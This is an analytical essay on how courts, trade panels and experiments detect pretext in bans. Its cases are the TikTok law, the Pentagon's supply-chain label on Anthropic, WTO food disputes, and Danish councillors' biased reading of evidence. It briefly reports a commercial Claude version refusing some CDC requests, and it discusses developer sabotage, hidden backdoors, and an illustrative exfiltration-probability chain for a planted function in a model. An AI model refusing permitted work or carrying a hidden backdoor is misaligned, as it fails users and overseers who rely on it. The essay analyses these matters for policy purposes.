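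TikTok argued that the government's worry about content tainted the whole law. The justices concluded from the legislative record that Congress would have passed the law for the data reason alone, without deciding how to treat a law that has one acceptable reason and one doubtful one. Their test is sensible because a bad motive matters less if the decision would have been the same without it. But the record is weak evidence of what several hundred legislators were thinking, because the people who draft committee reports know that judges may read them. In May 2024, after the law had passed, Senator Mitt Romney linked the strong support for it to the number of posts about Palestinians on TikTok. He could not speak for the others, but his remark suggests that content mattered more to some of them than the record shows.

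The same package of legislation provides better evidence that the worry about data was real, because it also barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive personal data to China and other adversaries. Legislators who cared only about TikTok's videos would have had little reason to pass that restriction.

The Court also deferred to the government's prediction that China might use TikTok to collect data. TikTok argued that China had easier ways to get the same data, but the justices gave the government's judgment "substantial respect" and accepted that legislators often have to act on predictions without complete evidence. The ruling shows that the fear was reasonable, but not how likely China was to use TikTok this way. An assessor who already knows the evidence should not count the ruling as additional evidence against ByteDance.

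The government had also given the judges classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court both said they had based their decisions on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, writing that "efforts to inject secret evidence into judicial proceedings present obvious constitutional concerns". He was still convinced that personal data was in danger and thought officials had been right to reject the safeguards. But he doubted the argument about content, because what one person calls covert manipulation another calls "editorial discretion".

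His objection is partly about accuracy, since a company can't point out a mistake in a charge it can't see. Secret evidence is also selective, like a ministry's single worst test result, because the government chooses which secrets to file. Outsiders can check the courts' reasoning because the courts left the classified material out. Nobody without a clearance knows whether that material would have strengthened the case, so an outside assessor should give it almost no weight.

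### A year without enforcement

TikTok shut off its service for American users on the evening of 18 January. It restored service the next day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to suspend the ban. On 20 January he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he later issued four more such orders, the last of which ran until 23 January 2026. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Apple and Google that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's duties on national security and foreign affairs. The White House opened a TikTok account in August 2025.

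If the flow of data to ByteDance was an urgent danger, the government left Americans exposed to it for another year. That is weak evidence about Congress's sincerity, because Congress passed the law and Trump delayed its enforcement. Trump had tried to ban the app in 2020 and opposed a ban in 2024. His orders delaying enforcement suggest that he did not think the danger urgent, or that other things mattered more to him. They are not evidence about what China did with the data, and a danger can be real without being urgent, since a spy agency would build up files on people over many years. But the justices had decided a difficult case in a week because the deadline was so close, and Trump then ignored it.

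The sale closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15% of a new American company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law treats an app as foreign-controlled. Oracle looks after American users' data, and the new company retrains a recommendation algorithm it licenses from ByteDance.

This arrangement is much like Project Texas with different owners, including the company that was going to inspect the app. The new ownership addresses the government's distrust of ByteDance, but the law also forbade cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm and left the president to decide whether a sale met its terms.

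### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the Anthropic case, the government used laws written with foreign saboteurs in mind against an American company. The motive could not have been protectionist, so the case tests whether courts can detect a partisan one. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of it undisputed.

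The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department accepted those terms for about two years. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

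On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label on X and added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic.

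Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the department's security concern in a four-page memo on 2 March. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the department would have "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hegseth formalised the label on 3 March under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

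### What persuaded Judge Lin

Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, 2026). She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). On 27 August, with the government's file in front of her, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

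Lin drew much of her evidence from officials' own words. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, had upheld an executive order in another case despite hostile remarks in a sheet of talking points. Lin distinguished that case because here the hostility was in the orders themselves.

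She also found no technical basis for the main concern in the memo. The file contained no explanation of how Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and Anthropic's executives swore that it could not. Once the department has installed a model, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off, and the department tests each new model before using it. In this respect Claude was closer to a downloaded model than to a hosted service, so the worry about Kaspersky's live update channel did not apply. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin's finding depends on that concession and on undisputed sworn statements, which are enough to decide a lawsuit but are not an independent inspection.

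The government's reason also changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. By 24 March he was discussing only the risk in new versions of Claude, and the government's lawyers later said real-time access was not the department's true concern.

The most interesting evidence is that the department kept pursuing Claude. On 4 March, two days after Michael had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, he sent its chief executive, Dario Amodei, new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

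Government lawyers replied that the department would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for its public statements. This argument has some force. If the only danger was that Anthropic restricted lawful uses, a new contract would have removed it, so it made sense to seek one. But the lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. In that case no contract could have made the company safe, and Michael was trying to buy from a company the government suspected of being willing to sabotage its own product. The government needed both theories, the first to explain the email and the second to satisfy the law.

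The government's lawyers made another concession that is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. They said the label would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website. Someone who thought Anthropic might poison Claude would worry about the code it wrote. However, the department could still forbid that use separately, and the lawyers had a reason to make the label sound narrow in court.

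Lin then asked, much as the Supreme Court had in the TikTok case, whether the government would have acted the same way without the suspect motive. She required the government to prove what it would have done, not just what it could lawfully have done, since almost any decision could have had a lawful reason. She found that it had failed to do so.

### The appeals court's opposite answer

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. That label rested on a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly than the older law in Lin's case, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the 2018 law to cover the risk that any person, even one with good intentions, might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The test, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

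Anthropic may have no way to switch off an installed model, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new one, and the military will want new ones. A supplier could therefore stop the military from doing something lawful without wishing to harm it. The record contains a mild example from 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and nothing suggests malice. Testing might not reveal every such limit. At a July hearing, Justice Department lawyers said AI models were too "enormous and opaque" to evaluate like hardware, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, objected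 that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for the military.

This is the best argument for the label, and it applies to every company that trains its own models. Anthropic stood out because it had openly refused two uses. The refusal makes a future Claude a little more likely to balk at those uses, but someone planning sabotage would have done better to sign the contract and say nothing. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

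The two courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded it for refusing a contract term. They disagreed partly because they were judging different acts. The appeals court reviewed an exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which the contract dispute could plausibly explain. Lin also reviewed a ban across the whole government, including agencies with no role in national security, and a boycott that the government admitted had no legal basis. A contract dispute with the military does not explain why a housing finance regulator should stop using Claude. The evidence for a partisan motive is therefore strong for the ban and the boycott and much weaker for the exclusion.

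Judges can have partisan motives too. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the D.C. Circuit majority. But George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson, and she sided with Anthropic.

The exclusion remains in force. On 3 September, a week after Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*). This was consistent with the ruling, which had set aside only the label under the older law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to grant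 it because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### Signs of pretext

A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. The two cases suggest several signs of pretext that a court, or anyone else with the file, can check for.

| Sign | TikTok law | Anthropic labels |
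|---|---|---|
| The decision came before the analysis | No, years of negotiation came first | Yes, Michael wrote his memo after the public announcement |
| Officials gave another reason at the time | Some legislators talked about content | Yes, in the orders themselves |
| Officials did not act as if they believed the danger | A later president did not enforce the law | Yes, the same officials kept seeking a contract |
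| The reason changed under challenge | No | Yes, from live interference to future versions |
| The usual assessor did not do the work | No | Yes, the negotiator wrote the risk assessment |
| The remedy went beyond the danger | Disputed, since ByteDance could sell | Yes, the boycott covered business unrelated to the military |

The department's own rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk for a supply chain label. Michael said a reorganisation had moved the job to his office, but the department had not amended the rule. The older law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any.

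Most of these signs can have an innocent cause. Officials often have a view before the paperwork starts, and the Supreme Court has held that this alone does not invalidate a decision. Lin thought the timing was much worse here, because Michael wrote the only analysis one business day after the announcement. The department's order let it keep using Claude for up to six months, which may be because an army cannot immediately replace its only AI supplier, even one it distrusts. Michael said in May that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

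A genuine emergency might have produced the late memo, the missing discussion of alternatives and the wrong author, so those three signs should count as roughly one piece of evidence. The changed reason and the email to Amodei are more informative because haste does not explain them.

### What judges cannot or will not check

A court that defers to the government may never examine its motive. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label while it considered the case, on grounds that did not depend on whether the department's reason was true. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

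The legal question may also not depend on whether the developer is hostile. The D.C. Circuit decided that the 2018 law does not require bad intent, so it could uphold the label without finding that Anthropic was hostile. It wrote that it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". A foreign regulator who cited the American label as proof that Claude might contain sabotage would be misreading it.

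The government put its whole file on the public docket in Anthropic's case, so Anthropic's lawyers could show how little was in it. In a case that depended on intercepted messages or a spy's report, the accused company might see only part of the file. In 2014, after the president blocked a wind farm purchase by Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, the D.C. Circuit ruled that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it, but the ruling gave it no right to see the classified evidence.

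Even a company that wins its challenge has usually been harmed before the court rules. Anthropic waited a month for its first court order. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts, and one partner had moved a government contract to a competitor's model. In April, a contracting industry source told Nextgov/FCW, a government technology news site, that companies feared losing work over their "public stances", Washington Technology later reported. A ruling cannot undo that fear, and Lin's does not require the department to buy anything from Anthropic.

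The remedy can be weaker still for a foreign company. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled on a complaint by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The judges held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply first, and that they could not presume a reply would have made no difference. But they left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered. Lin relied on the decision in her ruling. A month after the Hesai decision, a panel of the same court treated the lack of notice to Anthropic as harmless, because the company had since replied and the secretary had not changed his mind.

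## Trade tribunals and the scientific basis of a ban

Hesai, the Chinese sensor maker, had to challenge the Pentagon's label in an American court. When a country blocks imports of a product, the maker's home government can also complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which appoints a panel to judge the dispute, normally with no members from either country. Food is where the WTO has the longest experience of telling real precautions from disguised protectionism, because a health rule is an easy way to shut out foreign farmers. Its Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement) has set tests for this since 1995.

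| Article | What it requires of a country |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | Apply a measure only as far as necessary, and do not keep it "without sufficient scientific evidence" |
| 5.1 | Base the measure on an assessment of the risk |
| 5.5 | Avoid arbitrary differences in how strictly it treats comparable risks, if they result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade |
| 5.6 | Restrict trade no more than its chosen level of protection requires |
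| 5.7 | If the evidence is insufficient, act provisionally, look for what is missing and review the measure |

Each country chooses its own level of protection, which may be stricter than international standards. The tests apply to how it pursues that level.

### Europe's hormone ban

In the 1980s the European Communities, now the European Union, forbade farmers to give cattle hormones to speed their growth, and banned imports of meat from treated cattle. The United States and Canada, where the practice was common, complained. In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO panels, ruled that no risk assessment supported the import ban.

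Most of the many studies Europe submitted concluded that five of the six hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Others showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, which the judges found relevant but not specific enough, because these studies did not examine the residues left in meat. One expert had put the risk at somewhere between zero and one in a million, but he had not studied the residues either. There was almost no evidence about the sixth hormone, partly because the United States and Canada declined to submit their own material, calling it confidential. Europe still lost on that hormone because it had no assessment of its own.

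Europe also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones and that inspectors might not catch them. The panel had refused to consider this because it considered abuse a matter of risk management, not risk assessment. The Appellate Body overruled it and held that an assessment may cover danger in "the real world where people live and work and die". But Europe had never assessed the danger of abuse. The closest thing in the record was a conference study that offered a framework for such an assessment.

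In other respects the judges gave governments a lot of room. A risk need not reach any minimum size, and a government may follow a respected minority of scientists or rely on another country's assessment. The judges also rejected the panel's rule that Europe had to show its officials had actually taken the science into account. The test is whether the science reasonably supports the measure. A study written years later could therefore justify a ban that officials had adopted for bad reasons, whereas an American judge looking for a pretext would treat the late study as suspicious.

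The judges considered motive under Article 5.5, which requires the complaining country to show that the other side treats comparable risks differently, that the difference is unjustifiable, and that the result is discrimination or disguised protection. The panel had compared the hormones added to cattle with those that occur naturally in food, noting that eggs and broccoli can contain more than treated meat does. The Appellate Body called that comparison absurd, since no government could ban eggs and broccoli. But Europe also let farmers feed piglets carbadox, which is known to cause cancer, with no limit on residues, and the judges found that difference in treatment unjustifiable.

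Although Europe lost on the scientific evidence, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to find that the ban was disguised protectionism. The panel had inferred protectionism from the size of the difference in protection levels, from Europe's wish to reduce its beef surplus, and from the fact that European farmers had used the hormones much less than American ones before the ban. The last point has some force, because a ban costs farmers less if they seldom used the hormones. But Europe had imposed the same ban on its own farmers, and the record showed real public alarm after scandals over black-market veterinary drugs.

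### Australia's salmon ban

Australia had kept out uncooked salmon since 1975 to protect its fish from disease. In 1995 a draft government report recommended admitting Pacific salmon caught in the ocean, under certain conditions. The final report, in 1996, recommended keeping the ban. Canada complained, and in 1998 the WTO Appellate Body found that the final report was not a proper risk assessment. The report considered whether 24 diseases might arrive but not how likely that was, and it listed five possible policies without comparing how well they would work. Australia pointed to the many unknowns, but the judges held that a government must assess the risk despite them.

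Australia also admitted frozen herring for use as bait and live ornamental fish, which were at least as likely to bring in disease. This time the judges did find disguised protection.

| Sign | Europe's hormone ban | Australia's salmon ban |
|---|---|---|
| No adequate risk assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Lenient treatment of a comparable risk | Yes, for carbadox | Yes, for bait and ornamental fish |
| Large gap in treatment | Yes, no residues against unlimited residues | Yes, a ban against admission |
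| Unexplained reversal of official advice | None found | Yes, between 1995 and 1996 |
| Home producers free of similar controls | No | Possibly |
| Verdict on disguised protection | Not shown | Shown |

The first three signs appear in both cases, so they can't explain the different verdicts. The panel thought that "domestic pressures to protect the Australian salmon industry" might well have caused the reversal. It also doubted that Australia controlled the movement of salmon within its own borders as strictly as it controlled imports, though the judges gave this little weight. They weighed the signs together and treated none as proof on its own. They rejected a sixth sign, discrimination between salmon and other fish, because it followed from the unequal treatment they had already counted. Counting one security firm's report again each time a newspaper repeats it is the same kind of double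 counting.

The Appellate Body could not decide whether a milder rule would have been enough, partly because Australia's report had never evaluated the alternatives. Australia's poor assessment therefore helped it avoid one adverse finding. To stop countries from gaining a similar advantage through vagueness, the Appellate Body held that a country must define its level of protection precisely enough for others to test, and that a panel may infer the level from the measure itself if the country does not.

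Taylor (2000) reports in *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines* that Australia lifted the ban on 19 July 1999 and issued new import guidelines, which Canada also challenged. The Government of Canada's *Dispute Settlement* (2000) reproduces a letter of 16 May recording that the two governments had settled a remaining dispute about when imported salmon could leave quarantine.

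### Japan's apple rules

Fire blight is a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees that wind, rain and insects carry to open blossoms. To keep it out, Japan set ten conditions for importing American apples. The apples had to come from approved orchards in Washington or Oregon with 500-metre buffer zones, and officials had to inspect them at least three times a year. Packers had to soak the apples in a chlorine solution, disinfect the containers and the packing building, and keep fruit for Japan apart from the rest.

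The panel traced the steps by which an apple could start an outbreak. A ripe apple that looked healthy was unlikely to be infected. If an infected one was shipped, the bacteria could survive the journey, but they would still have to reach a living plant in Japan, and no experiment had shown that happening. The panel judged the risk negligible and the ten conditions "clearly disproportionate" to it. In 2003 the WTO Appellate Body agreed that Japan was keeping the conditions without sufficient evidence, though it added that the panel's method would not suit every case.

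Japan argued that errors in sorting, or illegal shipments, might let unripe or damaged apples through. The judges accepted that a country may consider such risks, but said that whoever asserts a fact has to prove it. Japan's only example of a failed export check was a shipment of American apples to Taiwan that contained moth larvae. Japan also wanted the panel to defer to Japan's cautious reading of the science. The judges refused because Japan would then have been judging its own evidence.

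Its last defence was Article 5.7. A provisional measure has to meet four conditions:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The country acts on the pertinent information it has.
3. It seeks the information it lacks.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

Japan said that scientists still did not know how fire blight had crossed oceans. The Appellate Body replied that uncertainty is different from insufficient evidence. Evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, and two centuries of study had produced more than enough evidence for one. But the judges accepted that a large body of research could still be insufficient if it gave no reliable answer.

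Japan revised its rules, and the United States complained again. In 2005 a WTO compliance panel examined the revised rules and four new studies. It again found against Japan, which then dropped most of its demands.

### Who may advise the judges

中川 (2008), in *米国－ＥＣホルモンケースに係る対抗措置の継続*, recounts that Europe kept its hormone ban and missed its deadline of 13 May 1999, and that by 1 August the United States and Canada had imposed duties of 100% on selected European goods. Europe commissioned 17 studies, and in 2003 it adopted a new directive that banned one hormone, oestradiol, permanently and the other five provisionally. Europe said this met its obligations, but the United States and Canada disagreed and kept their duties, so Europe brought a case against them.

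The new panel took advice from two scientists, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, who had sat on JECFA, the joint expert committee on food additives of two UN agencies. Boisseau had chaired the committee's 1999 session on the hormones, and Boobis had helped write its report. JECFA's assessments were the main evidence that the hormones were safe, and Europe argued that those assessments were out of date. The panel had therefore asked both men to judge a rival to an assessment they had helped produce.

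In 2008 the WTO Appellate Body found this unfair. Its test was whether there was an objective basis for thinking that an expert's independence or impartiality was likely to be affected, or for justifiable doubts about it. Strong opinions did not disqualify an expert, and neither did Boobis's funding from drug companies, since Europe had not linked those companies to the hormones. But the Appellate Body reasoned that people who had taken part in JECFA's evaluations would naturally tend to defend its approach, and Boisseau had used JECFA's safe daily intakes to judge Europe's assessment.

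The panel had a reasonable defence, since it needed people who knew JECFA's work in detail, and scientists often review findings that contradict their own. Canada added that JECFA worked by consensus, so its reports did not belong to any one member, and that excluding such people would leave few qualified experts. The judges answered that members who join a consensus tend to identify with it. They also noted that the panel had asked the two men to assess whether Europe's assessment was good enough, as well as to explain JECFA's work.

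The ruling reversed the panel's findings against the new ban, but the judges lacked the facts to decide whether the ban was lawful. Both sides claimed success. Europe welcomed the finding on experts in a news item from the WTO (2008), although it still faced sanctions. According to Drovers' *WTO vindicates sanctions in the EU-hormone dispute*, the American trade representative, Susan Schwab, said that countries under sanctions "must do more than simply claim compliance". In 2009 the two sides agreed that Europe would admit more hormone-free beef while Washington phased out its duties. The ban stayed in force after the lawsuits ended, so Europe in effect made trade concessions to keep a measure it had failed to justify.

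### The national-security exception

A government that calls a ban a security measure faces a much looser test. Under Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main WTO treaty on goods, a country may take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided the action relates to nuclear materials or military supplies, or is taken during war or another emergency in international relations.

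No panel had interpreted this article until 2019, when one ruled on Ukraine's complaint about Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Central Asia. Russia claimed that the panel had no power to review its decision, and the United States, though not a party, also argued that panels could not review such claims. The panel disagreed. It decided for itself that an emergency existed, which was easy given the fighting since 2014. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019), it let Russia judge whether the restrictions were necessary, as long as Russia acted in good faith. In practice, the measures only had to be "not implausible" as protection for the interests Russia named.

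Russia won, but *Separating the Political from the Economic* reports an economic analysis that found obvious commercial motives for the restrictions, which casts doubt on both their plausibility as security measures and Russia's good faith. The panel's test could not detect these motives, because a restriction can plausibly serve security and still benefit home producers. Most bans on a rival power's technology would pass the test, so an outsider can learn very little from a pass about why the government imposed the ban. The article leaves open whether a government should face a stricter test when the emergency is far from war.

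The emergency requirement was harder to meet. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on steel and aluminium, including imports from allies, and called them a security measure. In December 2022 WTO panels ruled for China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey because the United States had not imposed the tariffs during a war or comparable emergency. The United States rejected the rulings, repeated its position that the WTO cannot review national-security decisions, and kept the tariffs.

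A country that loses before a World Trade Organization panel can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing "into the void", as *Appeals after the Appellate Body* puts it. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, so the ruling never becomes final.

### Which tests would suit an AI model

These rulings concerned hormones, fish and apples, not software. The SPS Agreement does not cover software, and the WTO leaves most government purchasing to a separate agreement that many members have not joined, so a ban on DeepSeek in government offices would largely escape review. A regulator could still adopt the tests voluntarily, but how well they would fit software can only be inferred.

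The demand for specific evidence applies well to AI models. Like the general cancer studies, a study showing that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models describes a whole class of products. To justify banning one Chinese model from hospitals, a regulator would need evidence about that model in that use. The comparison in Article 5.5 also applies, and it is broader than the same-standard check because the products compared need not be of the same kind. A regulator could compare the Chinese model with an American model that has similar flaws, or perhaps with a foreign office program that has the same access to patients' files. The salmon case also gives regulators a reason to keep their drafts and explain every reversal.

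The step-by-step method from the apple case needs more care when applied to an adversary who, unlike a bacterium, can plan the whole route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a school runs a downloaded Chinese model on a computer with no internet connection. For pupils' records to reach Beijing, the developer must have planted a function that collects them (2%), something must trigger it (5%), and the records must get off the computer (1%). Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000. But a developer that had planted the function would probably also arrange the trigger, and might infect a teacher's memory stick to carry the records out. If those two steps then had chances of 80% and 10%, the risk would be 1 in 625, which is 160 times higher. Each step's probability has to assume that the adversary has already managed the steps before it.

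AI also lacks the settled science behind the apple ruling. Developers can replace a model within months, while Europe took more than five years to adopt a new directive after losing its case. Article 5.7 therefore looks like the better template for most AI restrictions. For example, a regulator could suspend a chatbot hosted in China for six months, publish a list of what it needs to know about the servers and staff, and decide again when it has the answers. This works less well for hidden backdoors, because no existing test could settle whether a model has one. Provisional bans can also last. Europe called its 2003 ban on five hormones provisional, but it became permanent in practice. A regulator could reduce that risk by saying in advance what evidence would end the suspension.

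Secrecy is the hardest obstacle. In the food cases, both sides could usually read the same studies. With an AI model, the developer holds the training records and the government may hold intelligence reports. Article XXI lets a country withhold information if it considers disclosure harmful to its security. A tribunal could not then require whoever asserts a fact to prove it, at least not in public.

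The rule on experts would be somewhat difficult to apply to AI. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together. If Moonshot produced a competing assessment, the two agencies' testers could explain how they reached their own results, but under the 2008 ruling they should not judge Moonshot's. Canada's concern about a shortage of experts is more serious here, since many qualified people work for Moonshot's competitors or for the agencies. A regulator could look to institutes in third countries, such as the Japanese one that tested GLM-5.3.

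A Chinese complaint against an American AI ban would probably end as the steel cases did. An American complaint against China would have the same weakness, because China could also block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Some WTO members have set up an interim appeals arrangement to avoid this. At the end of 2023 its 26 participants included China and the EU but not the United States. Any final ruling on whether a ban on a foreign AI model was a genuine precaution is therefore more likely to come from a dispute between the EU and China.

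## Experiments on biased reading of evidence

Judges and trade panels examine a decision after officials have made it, whereas an experimenter can give hundreds of people the same evidence, change one detail for half of them, and compare their verdicts. Most of these experiments test members of the public, but political scientists have also tested elected politicians, whose position is closer to that of a minister judging a rival developer. Researchers have also begun to test AI models, which assessors now use to grade other models' answers.

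### Danish councillors and the better supplier

In November 2014, political scientists emailed all 2,445 members of Denmark's city councils, which run local schools, elder care and other services. In one experiment, 889 councillors saw a table showing how many users were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two elder care suppliers, and had to say which supplier performed better. Raw counts were not enough to compare the suppliers, so the councillors had to work out percentages. For example, with invented numbers, a supplier that satisfies 166 of 200 users does better than one that satisfies 224 of 300. The better supplier always satisfied 83.0% of its users and the other 74.7%.

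Political views made no difference to the answers of councillors who saw the suppliers named "supplier A" and "supplier B". Other councillors saw the same figures labelled as a municipal supplier and a private one. Danish parties have argued for more than two decades about using private firms for public services, and councillors had given their views on this earlier in the survey. With the municipal and private labels, 92% of the councillors who would most welcome the correct answer found it, compared with 57% of those who would least welcome it. Among the Danish public, the figures were 83% and 32%. Councillors read the table more accurately than the public, but their views affected their answers about as much.

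The researchers found the same pattern with other services. Councillors compared two schools, one with 84% of parents satisfied and the other with 75%, and two road contractors rated by drivers. Under neutral labels, 73–77% of councillors answered correctly. With "public" and "private" labels, 84–98% did so when the correct answer suited their views, and 38–61% when it went most strongly against them. Among members of the public, the labels distorted answers about schools but not about roads, a less contested subject.

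A further experiment tested whether more evidence would reduce the bias. Councillors compared two rehabilitation centres on one, three or five kinds of injury. The same centre was better for every kind, with about 83% of treatments succeeding against 75% at the other. When the private centre was better, the gap in correct answers between councillors who liked the answer and those who did not grew from 28 percentage points with one kind of injury to 50 with five. Councillors who liked the answer became better at finding it, while the others hardly changed. The gap grew about as much when the public centre was better, but that increase could have been due to chance, and members of the public showed no such pattern. It is reasonable to conclude that extra evidence did not reduce the bias, but less certain that it made the bias worse.

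A councillor can also give a wrong answer without any motive, for example by glancing at a confusing table and guessing from past experience that municipal suppliers are better. The researchers had asked what the figures showed, not which kind of supplier is better in general, but they accepted that they could not rule out such explanations. They thought motivated reasoning more likely. The problem for a regulator is the same either way, because the errors lean towards what the reader already believed.

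### When giving reasons makes bias worse

Requiring officials to explain themselves is an obvious remedy, since earlier studies found that it makes ordinary people more careful and less biased. The researchers therefore told some participants in the elder care experiment that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who thought the other supplier was better.

The requirement seemed to help the public a little, though the result was statistically weak. But among councillors, it widened the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers from 35 points to 54. The last two columns of the table below convert these results into likelihood ratios, which measure how much a strongly committed person's verdict should change the view of someone who has not seen the figures.

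| Group | Correct when unwelcome | Correct when welcome | Likelihood ratio of a welcome verdict | Likelihood ratio of an unwelcome verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no reasons required | 57% | 92% | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| Councillors, reasons required | 44% | 98% | 1.8 | 22 |
| Public, no reasons required | 32% | 83% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Public, reasons required | 47% | 81% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

A councillor who strongly favours municipal services names the municipal supplier as better 92% of the time when it is better and 43% of the time when it is worse. The likelihood ratio of that verdict is therefore 0.92 / 0.43, or 2.1. If she names the private supplier, the ratio is 0.57 / 0.08, or 7.1. The second ratio is less reliable, since it would fall to 5.7 if the 92% were really 90%. These figures describe people with the strongest views and assume that both sides make errors at the same rate. They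 suggest that a minister's verdict against a foreign competitor deserves some weight, and a verdict in its favour considerably more.

Lack of effort does not explain why the councillors became more biased. In a separate experiment, participants had to click on boxes to see how two schools compared on five measures. Councillors who had to give reasons spent 29.3 seconds reading the boxes, compared with 24.3 seconds for the others. If the elder care results apply here, they used the extra effort to defend what they already thought.

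Having to give reasons made councillors more biased only if they had held office for five years or more. Newly elected councillors showed no increase. The experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when the figures suited them and otherwise to write about local conditions, such as fairness or staff training. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result is tentative, but it fits the idea that politicians learn on the job to defend a position. Strong interest in politics does not explain the effect, because the members of the public most interested in politics became less biased when they had to give reasons.

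Politicians can also change the standard by which they judge a result. In an experiment published in 2018, politicians further to the left usually ranked pupils' wellbeing above academic results, but reversed that order when they saw that public schools did better academically. An official who sees danger in both low and high scores from a Chinese model may be doing the same thing.

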